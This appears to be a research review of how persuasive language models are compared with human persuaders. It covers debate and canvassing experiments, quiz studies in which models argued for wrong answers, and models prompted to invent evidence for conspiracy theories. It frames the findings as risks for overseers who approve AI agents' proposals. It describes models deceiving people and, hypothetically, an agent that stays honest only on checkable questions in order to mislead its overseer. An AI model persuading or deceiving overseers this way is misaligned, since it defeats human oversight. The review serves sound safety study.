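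However, the prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, and the human debaters wrote more than it did. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote more than the humans.

### Pooled evidence up to 2025

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies, including those by Bai and Salvi, with 17,422 participants in total. They searched for papers up to May 22, 2025, and accepted only direct comparisons between language models and human communicators. They assessed 49 papers in full and rejected 42, mostly because of the study design.

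The studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The pooled value was 0.02 in the models' favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If the standard deviation were 25 points, models would lead by half a point, with an interval from 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead.

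The average is close to zero, but the results varied between studies. By the usual measure, *I*², about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, and the rest was due to chance. The twelve comparisons included GPT-3 writing propaganda, GPT-4 telling stories about health, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 discussing politics. Nearly half the participants came from the Claude study, the earlier work by Chen's group on campaign advertisements. An average across such different studies doesn't show that models and people were equally persuasive in any particular setting.

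Hölbling and colleagues looked for the cause of the disagreement. The choice of model, the format and the topic each explained little separately, but together in one statistical model they explained 82% of the variation. In that analysis, language models did 0.49 standard deviations better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages, which would be a very large difference. However, the analysis estimated six numbers from twelve data points, and it ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4 as a persuader, which is hard to believe. The researchers warned that it might be fitting noise. They also found some evidence of small-study bias on one test and none on another.

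An earlier meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), also found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall, but it largely covered older technology. It pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants on AI communicators such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors.

### Debaters and canvassers against frontier models

Hackenburg and colleagues published a much harder test in June 2026 and updated it after contacting the persuadees again in September. They analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the opinion experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models came from four companies and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers prompted all of them to persuade mainly by providing information.

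Each human group in the table argued about the same ten issues. Effects and leads are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the leads.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
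| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The laypeople who did best in the tournament were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. The debaters, who included four world champions and averaged nine years of competitive experience, were about one point more persuasive than that. The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, although a typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations in their career. The differences among the human groups are about as large as the gap that remained between the best group and the models.

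The humans probably did not lose for lack of effort. Canvassers earned £140 an hour. The debaters and selected laypeople earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for each conversation, which averaged £8 to £10 and depended on how well they did relative to the models. They also did not tire, as their effectiveness did not decline from one conversation to the next.

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

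The table may understate how much coaching helped the debaters. The models' lead of 4.6 points over uncoached debaters is based on the models' average across several experiments, while their lead of 4.1 over coached debaters is based on their result in the same experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group with the models tested in the same experiment, the lead fell from 6.0 points over uncoached debaters to 4.1 over coached ones. About half of that fall came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest from a slightly lower score for the models.

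A group average could hide a few people who are as persuasive as a model, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each person in the lay and debater groups. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. Individual averages are noisy, since even the debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, so the researchers pulled each estimate toward the average of that person's group. After this adjustment, the best persuader, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in the same two experiments.

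Without that correction, three of the 318 estimates were higher than the models' at the conventional level of significance. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the models, about 16 would have reached that level by chance, so these three aren't evidence that anyone was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new recruit from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the models. This estimate assumes that skill follows a bell curve within each group, and a few hundred people are too few to show whether rare individuals are much more persuasive than that curve predicts. An overseer should still assume that a current model will be more persuasive than any human advocate they are likely to meet in a text chat.

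The models were ahead on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, and their lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of persuadees. The lead was larger among people who had disagreed with the stance at the start, who also had more room to move. It was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Models were also more persuasive on factual claims, for which *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a success rate of 83% for models and 65% for humans.

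Making the model write messages of human length at human speed did eliminate its lead over coached debaters. This suggests that the models' advantage depends on how much they can write in the time available.

Hackenburg and colleagues list several limits. The conversations were only in text, and speech or a face-to-face meeting might favor people, although the researchers cite studies in which video added little to political messages. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so they couldn't draw on the trust that a friend or a doctor has earned. The people being persuaded were paid volunteers from an online panel, and those who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the human persuaders in the study. The restriction to text matters less for an overseer who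 reads an agent's written proposals than for a voter who meets a candidate in person.

### Donations

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. It compared appeals by GPT-4.5 and by people in two experiments with 658 and 642 participants. The appeals were social media posts of at most 280 characters for six cancer charities. Participants read six posts and divided a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioral science, and in the second they were laypeople who earned more if their posts raised more. GPT-4.5's posts raised more money in both experiments, but the differences were small. With such short posts and so little money at stake, a large difference was hardly possible.

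In the £1 donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuaders had a whole conversation to make their case. Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent performer in the earlier experiments, competed against 18 canvassers from Appco UK. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers chose that charity to suit the canvassers. They prompted the model to explain what an individual donation would achieve, an approach that had worked well in a previous study of political action.

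The model increased donations by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The difference is 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. According to the paper's abstract, the model is nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio could be less than 2 or as high as 14.

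The model's advantage over the canvassers came mostly from larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the model, and the average donation among those who gave was 12.9 pence larger. Afterwards, the people asked to donate rated the model above the canvassers on every question about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including emotional appeal. The researchers note that people who have just been persuaded may simply rate everything about their partner more highly.

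The experiment shows that a model's advantage can extend beyond stated opinions to a decision that requires giving something up. But it compared a model with a well-researched prompt to canvassers who normally work in person and had to work by text.

### Why an early tie and a later lead are compatible

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a clear trajectory in these studies, in which models had caught up with ordinary persuaders a couple of years ago and now beat the best humans researchers can find. Tadepalli is probably right about the direction, but the figures don't form a trend line because the format, the prompts and the models all changed together. The essay's main argument is that there is no sign of comparable persuasion outside experiments.

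Models were level with laypeople in 2022 and 8.2 points ahead by the winter of 2025, an increase of almost 3 points a year, but part of this increase would have appeared even if the models had stayed the same. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from holding a conversation, and the prompt to use information added a further 2.3. Together these gains come to about 5 of the 8.2 points, though this is a rough estimate because they may overlap and human persuaders also benefit from being able to answer objections.

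The format of a comparison affects how much a model's strengths help it. A model knows a great deal and can write a long reply in under a second, but neither ability helps much in a 200-word message or in a debate where it may write only two sentences at a time. A layperson with a few minutes can also write a reasonable 200-word message. In a 14-minute conversation with no length limit, the layperson has to compose each answer while the other person waits, whereas the model can reply almost immediately. The same model could therefore tie with a layperson in the short formats and win easily in the long conversation.

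The effect of the prompt also varies by model. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 2025 experiments and found no overall benefit. The prompt slightly raised the persuasiveness of Claude, Gemini and Grok but lowered GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Whether an early study with a plain prompt underestimated its model's persuasiveness may therefore depend on which model it tested.

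To measure progress in the models alone, researchers would have to keep the human persuaders, the format and the prompts fixed and change only the model. Chen's group has come closest to doing this. In their earlier study, people either chatted with an older Claude model or watched a campaign advertisement, and the group found no significant difference in persuasion between the two. When they repeated the comparison in August 2025 in a very similar setting, all four newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. These results are better evidence than any comparison between the 2022 and 2026 experiments that models have become more persuasive, though they don't show how fast models are improving.

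## Testing whether models also persuade people of false answers

Experiments on political opinions can't show whether models are just as persuasive when they are wrong. If they are, an overseer's approval of a model's plan isn't evidence that the plan is good.

Suppose half of an agent's proposals are sound. If the agent persuades the overseer to approve 80% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones, four out of five approvals are correct. If it persuades the overseer to approve 80% of both, only half the approvals are correct, the same share as if the overseer approved proposals at random.

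In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani showed 697 people accurate and false tweets about health and science, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users, and asked which were accurate. When GPT-3 had written the tweets, people recognized accurate ones more often but also missed false ones slightly more often. The study measured whether readers could spot a false tweet, not whether a tweet changed their minds.

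### A quiz with paid persuaders

For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz in February 2025. Some participants answered ten questions, and others tried to influence their answers in a live chat. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

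Every question had two possible answers. The software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so nearly every quiz taker faced both honest and deceptive persuasion. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one. For example, one asked whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest asked for forecasts about the following two weeks, such as whether New York would be warmer.

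To motivate both sides, the researchers paid every participant £5 and gave another £10 to the most accurate quiz takers and the 50 most persuasive humans. They told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. They banned web searches and AI tools, and gave each pair two to three minutes per question. Claude's prompt described the quiz as a game in which lying was fine and to which everyone had consented. In one chat, Claude wrote that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour, not the Beagle, and that it remembered this from a class on the history of science.

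| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance when pushed toward the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Compliance when pushed toward the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when pushed toward the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when pushed toward the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Compliance is the share of answers that matched what the persuader wanted. It includes answers people would have given anyway, so the accuracy figures better measure the persuaders' effect. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

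Claude's lead was more robust for wrong answers than for right ones. When Schoenegger and colleagues removed 12 questions that nearly everyone could answer alone, Claude's lead in compliance toward right answers shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Its lead toward wrong answers was still almost 10 points. The forecasting questions make the compliance figures harder to interpret, because nobody knew the answers at the time. The researchers counted a forecast as right if it followed the recent trend, and the trend turned out to be correct for 14 of the 18 questions. Without the forecasting questions, Claude's lead was slightly larger in both directions.

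The questions with known answers also show how much an overseer could infer from being convinced. On these questions, quiz takers with a human partner agreed 89.8% of the time when the partner argued for the right answer and 28.2% of the time when the partner argued for a wrong one. With Claude as the partner, the rates were 94.0% and 40.0%. If the partner argues for right and wrong answers equally often, a quiz taker who agrees is right 76% of the time with a human partner and only 70% of the time with Claude. People who answered these questions alone were right about 80% of the time.

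Knowing that their partner was an AI seems to have offered people little protection. Nine in ten people paired with Claude recognized it as an AI and still followed it more than people followed humans. About half of those paired with a human wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and they complied about as often as the rest of that group.

The human persuaders were ordinary participants competing for a small bonus, so the quiz doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could out-argue an expert.

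### What the DeepSeek follow-up adds

A later revision of the paper added a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 559 new participants. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. Some of the conspiracies were real, such as the CIA's LSD tests on unwitting citizens.

DeepSeek raised people's accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Schoenegger and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using the trivia and invented-answer questions that appeared in both. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people complied 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 28.2% of the time with humans, a statistically significant difference. For right answers, compliance was 91.9% with DeepSeek and 89.8% with humans, a difference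 that could be due to chance.

Human persuaders had already brought almost nine in ten people to the right answer, which left DeepSeek little room to do better. Its smaller advantage on right answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at deceiving people than at informing them. Comparing odds partly allows for this. DeepSeek raised the odds of compliance by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 29% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones.

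Finding one significant result and one non-significant result also doesn't show that the two differ. DeepSeek's lead was 6.5 points for wrong answers and 2.1 points for right ones. The gap between them is 4.4 points, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 3, so chance could easily explain it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

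The follow-up found a second case of a model misleading people more often than paid humans did. It doesn't support the hope that models are more persuasive than people only when arguing for true answers.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested beliefs that people hold more firmly than quiz answers such as the name of Darwin's ship. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only those who leaned toward believing it.

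The treatment group then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given each person's own evidence and told to argue against the theory. An active control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, the model lowered belief by 16.8 points relative to the control group. More than a quarter of the treatment group no longer leaned toward believing their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect in the second experiment was 12.3 points. Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who did not reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

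These figures predate a correction. *Science* alerted readers to problems in the study, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The rules for excluding participants differed between the paper and the code, and a programming error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and they still report a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months.

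The errors probably did not produce the result, because other experiments have found it too. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the effect for theories about health. Members of the original team also found it in two further studies. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found it even when people thought the AI was a human, and *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

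The model in the 2024 experiments was also almost entirely accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and the rest as misleading rather than false. On this evidence alone, the model may have persuaded people because its claims were true.

### Talking people into them

Two years later, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each person chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

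The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI had trained not to refuse requests, and the second used the standard version. The fourth used newer models from four companies.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained not to refuse | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
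| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

For both versions of GPT-4o, the difference between how much the model raised and lowered belief in the conspiracies could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model argued for the conspiracies as readily as the altered one. The experiments had no control group, so some of the measured change in belief may be drift. But belief in the control groups of the 2024 experiments fell by only about 1% and 3%, so the drift was probably small.

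The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When told to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. An overseer can't rely on models to resist such instructions, since the other three companies' models complied at least 88% of the time under the same prompt.

In the first experiment, people rated the model's arguments for the conspiracies slightly higher than its arguments against them, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. Their trust in AI also rose somewhat more after it had argued for a conspiracy. This may be because people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued against a theory was also contradicting the person. An agent that tells an overseer what they already half believe would have the same advantage.

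### Correction and accurate claims

To avoid leaving people with false beliefs, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have lied. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation, including the first model's instructions, and rebutted that model's false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

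This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and began with a warning that a deceived overseer would not normally receive. For the same ethical reason, there was no two-month follow-up like the one in the 2024 study, so nobody has measured how long these people would hold a false belief if it went uncorrected.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracies remained as persuasive as before, but its arguments for them became much less so. In about 15% of the conversations, it failed to argue for the conspiracy, often because the facts it presented were evidence against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, belief rose 64% as much as with the standard prompt.

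That remaining effect is a problem for an overseer who plans to check an agent's claims one by one, because a model can choose true facts that look suspicious and leave out the context that explains them. Even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments respectively. An overseer could verify nearly every statement in a proposal and still reach the wrong conclusion about it.

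### Does truth have an advantage?

There is good reason to expect true claims to be easier to argue for. They usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people generally find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. But someone who is willing to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

The quiz results don't show whether Claude is more persuasive when it argues for true answers or for false ones, because that depends on how one measures the effect. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it deceived people and raised it by only 12.2 when it informed them. But people who worked alone were already right 70.2% of the time, so accuracy could rise by at most 29.8 points and fall by as many as 70.2. Claude achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss, so by this measure it was more persuasive when it informed people. In odds,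 the two effects are almost equal, since Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when it informed people and roughly halved them when it deceived them.

The conspiracy experiments are a fairer test because people started near the middle of the scale and could move about as far either way. On average, the models that followed their instructions were not clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing for falsehoods. The comparison is still imperfect because some of the theories may be true. For example, some participants chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is more plausible than a faked moon landing.

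Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often than arguing for a falsehood. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. This difference matters if an overseer starts with a firm view, because only a large change would reverse the decision.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by only 4 to 9 points after they heard the case for it from one of the three models that complied. None of these increases was statistically significant. An overseer who has to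 answer for an approval might be similarly cautious, though the participants may just have been embarrassed to endorse a conspiracy theory.

In all of these experiments, people had little opportunity to check what they heard. Quiz takers had two or three minutes and could rely only on memory, and nobody could look up the answer to a forecast. The conversations with GPT-4o about conspiracies contained about 40 claims in five or six minutes, or one every eight seconds. Costello and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can't check facts in the middle of such a conversation, so a false claim works as well as a true one if it looks like a fact. The experiments therefore show that models argue roughly as persuasively for false answers as for true ones when people have little chance to check the claims.

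Checking seems to favor the truth. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, people in both groups had the corrective conversation with GPT-4o. The conversation reversed the effect of arguments for the conspiracies and preserved the effect of arguments against them, even though GPT-4o was much older than the models that did the persuading. But GPT-4o had also read those models' instructions, which showed which models were lying. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong. Tools for verifying the chatbot's answers helped restore their skepticism.

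Quiz takers could also check their partner against what they already knew. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right answers didn't fall significantly. The trend implies that compliance with wrong answers dropped from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the last, not far above the average of 35% for human partners. When quiz takers stayed confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their compliance on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People who had the same experience with a human partner complied about as often afterwards as before.

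An overseer could use this by regularly asking the agent questions they already know the answers to. But the quiz software decided at random when Claude had to lie, so Claude often lied to people who knew the answer. An agent that could choose when to mislead might stay honest on every question the overseer could check.

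## Finding where the models' advantage comes from

The models' lead over human persuaders could come from their size, their training, their instructions, what they know about the person, how much they write, or how sure they sound. If the lead comes with general capability, it will grow as models improve, even if nobody wants them to be more persuasive. If it depends on something an overseer controls, such as message length, the overseer can remove it.

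### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues made the largest attempt to separate these sources, in experiments with almost 77,000 participants between December 2024 and May 2025. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied which of 19 models each person talked to, whether the model had extra training in persuasion, which of eight prompts it followed, and whether it had personal data about the person. They also counted and checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made across 707 issues.

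| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Effect it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal data | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The figure for size comes from comparing models pretrained with very different amounts of computing power. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Because such models usually differ in their later training too, the researchers gave the same basic training in conversation to open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power for pretraining added 1.8 points.

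Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size hardly mattered: a tenfold increase added an estimated 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although outside estimates put those two models' computing power at roughly 5 and 12 times GPT-4o's. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size as the March one, moved people 8.6 points. In a direct comparison between the two versions, OpenAI's later training added 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

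The prompts drew on theories of how people persuade each other. One told the model to tell stories, another to listen at length before arguing, and another to appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. The next best gained 1.4 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive, and the prompts for listening and moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better when humans use them, perhaps because people think of AI as less empathic. But in the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

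### How the reward model chose replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. At every turn, the persuading model drafted 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored each draft, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model didn't change, so the whole gain came from selecting among its drafts.

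Selection raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. Selection may be able to do more than these gains suggest, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same prompt, so the reward model couldn't also choose between facts and stories.

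The reward model learned what makes an argument persuasive from people's reactions, without anyone specifying it. A model trained for approval learns from people's ratings in much the same way, but here the score was for changing someone's mind rather than pleasing a rater.

### Personal data

Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, made models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave some models a person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In other conditions, they used this information in training, together with nine further items such as age, party and trust in AI. Personal data added 0.4 points on average, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and no method added more than one point.

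Other findings are more favorable to tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, reviews earlier experiments in which messages matched to personality or values beat generic ones. It contrasts these with large studies in which tailoring gained little over a strong generic prompt. The debates with GPT-4 also seem to favor tailoring, but they don't show how much personal data contributed, because the intervals for GPT-4's lead with and without that data overlap widely.

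Caffier and colleagues tailored appeals for cancer charities to readers' demographic groups. The tailored posts raised more money than generic ones in their second experiment but not in their first. Posts tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both, so tailoring can backfire when the persuader misjudges the reader's group. There is also little research on personalization. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly used it.

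The format may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so it had to choose one argument, and knowing the audience helps with that choice. A model that can make 25 claims in a conversation can try several arguments and see which works. This is speculative, but it would explain why personal data mattered so little in the longer conversations.

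The small average gain should reassure an overseer only slightly, because a few demographic facts and a short explanation of one opinion give a model very little information about a person. An agent trained on thousands of one overseer's ratings could learn which arguments that overseer accepts and which mistakes they tend to miss.

### Holding a model to human speed

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the models' lead depended on how much they could write. They randomly assigned the people being persuaded to coached debaters, to unrestricted models, or to models that had to roughly match a human debater's message length and writing speed. The restricted models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

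The restriction made the models 4.2 points less persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants were assigned to restricted models at random, so the restriction must have caused the drop.

However, the researchers shortened the models' messages and slowed their replies at the same time, and either change could have reduced persuasion. Shorter messages leave room for fewer arguments, and a long wait gives people time to think of objections. People's ratings of their partners suggest that the models were less persuasive because their messages contained less information. Scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7, and people found the restricted models more humanlike.

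The restricted models also held longer conversations than the debaters, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 4.7, so they wrote roughly a quarter more words per conversation. The debaters may therefore have been slightly more persuasive per word. Limiting messages to human length removes the model's lead, but an overseer still faces a model about as persuasive as an elite debater.

### Counting claims

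Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In 2025, they found that prompts that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, though with only eight prompts its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Training methods showed the same pattern. The reward model added 1.2 claims per conversation for open models and made them much more persuasive. For commercial models in the last experiment, it added only 0.3 claims and increased persuasion less.

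The number of claims varied more widely in the 2026 experiments. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human persuaders and models, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was equally close among the human groups alone. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and models. Persuasion was also more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

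These are correlations, even though they come from randomized experiments. Persuaders and prompts were assigned at random, so they caused the differences in opinion. But nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A persuader who makes more claims may also know more and choose better evidence, and a prompt to use facts changes more about a message than the number of facts in it.

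Claim density doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about three before coaching and fewer than five afterwards. Going from three claims to the unrestricted models' 37 takes about three and a half doublings. The persuasive effect rises by five or six points over that range, or roughly 1.5 points per doubling. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so on this estimate they should have won by about two points, but they tied. The debaters seem to have made up for making fewer claims in some other way.

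*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly by removing features of a conversation one at a time. In its first experiment, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. This is good evidence that factual argument matters, though the prompt also removed sources and logic and led the model to tell more stories instead.

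Another version kept its replies short. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. This is consistent with the idea that volume matters, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. If each doubling of claims adds 1.5 points to the effect, making a third fewer claims should reduce it by less than one point, which the experiment could easily have missed.

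Costello and colleagues suspect that the right evidence matters more than the amount of it. In their second experiment, a single message that addressed the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The amount could still help, because a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their own result. Another is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That would be worse for an overseer, because a model could then make a weak plan look strong by adding more arguments for it.

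Facts may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Sounding certain

A revised report of the quiz study with paid persuaders, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), suggests a different explanation: models persuade partly by expressing more conviction. The researchers counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them more often than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers went along more with persuaders who used them more.

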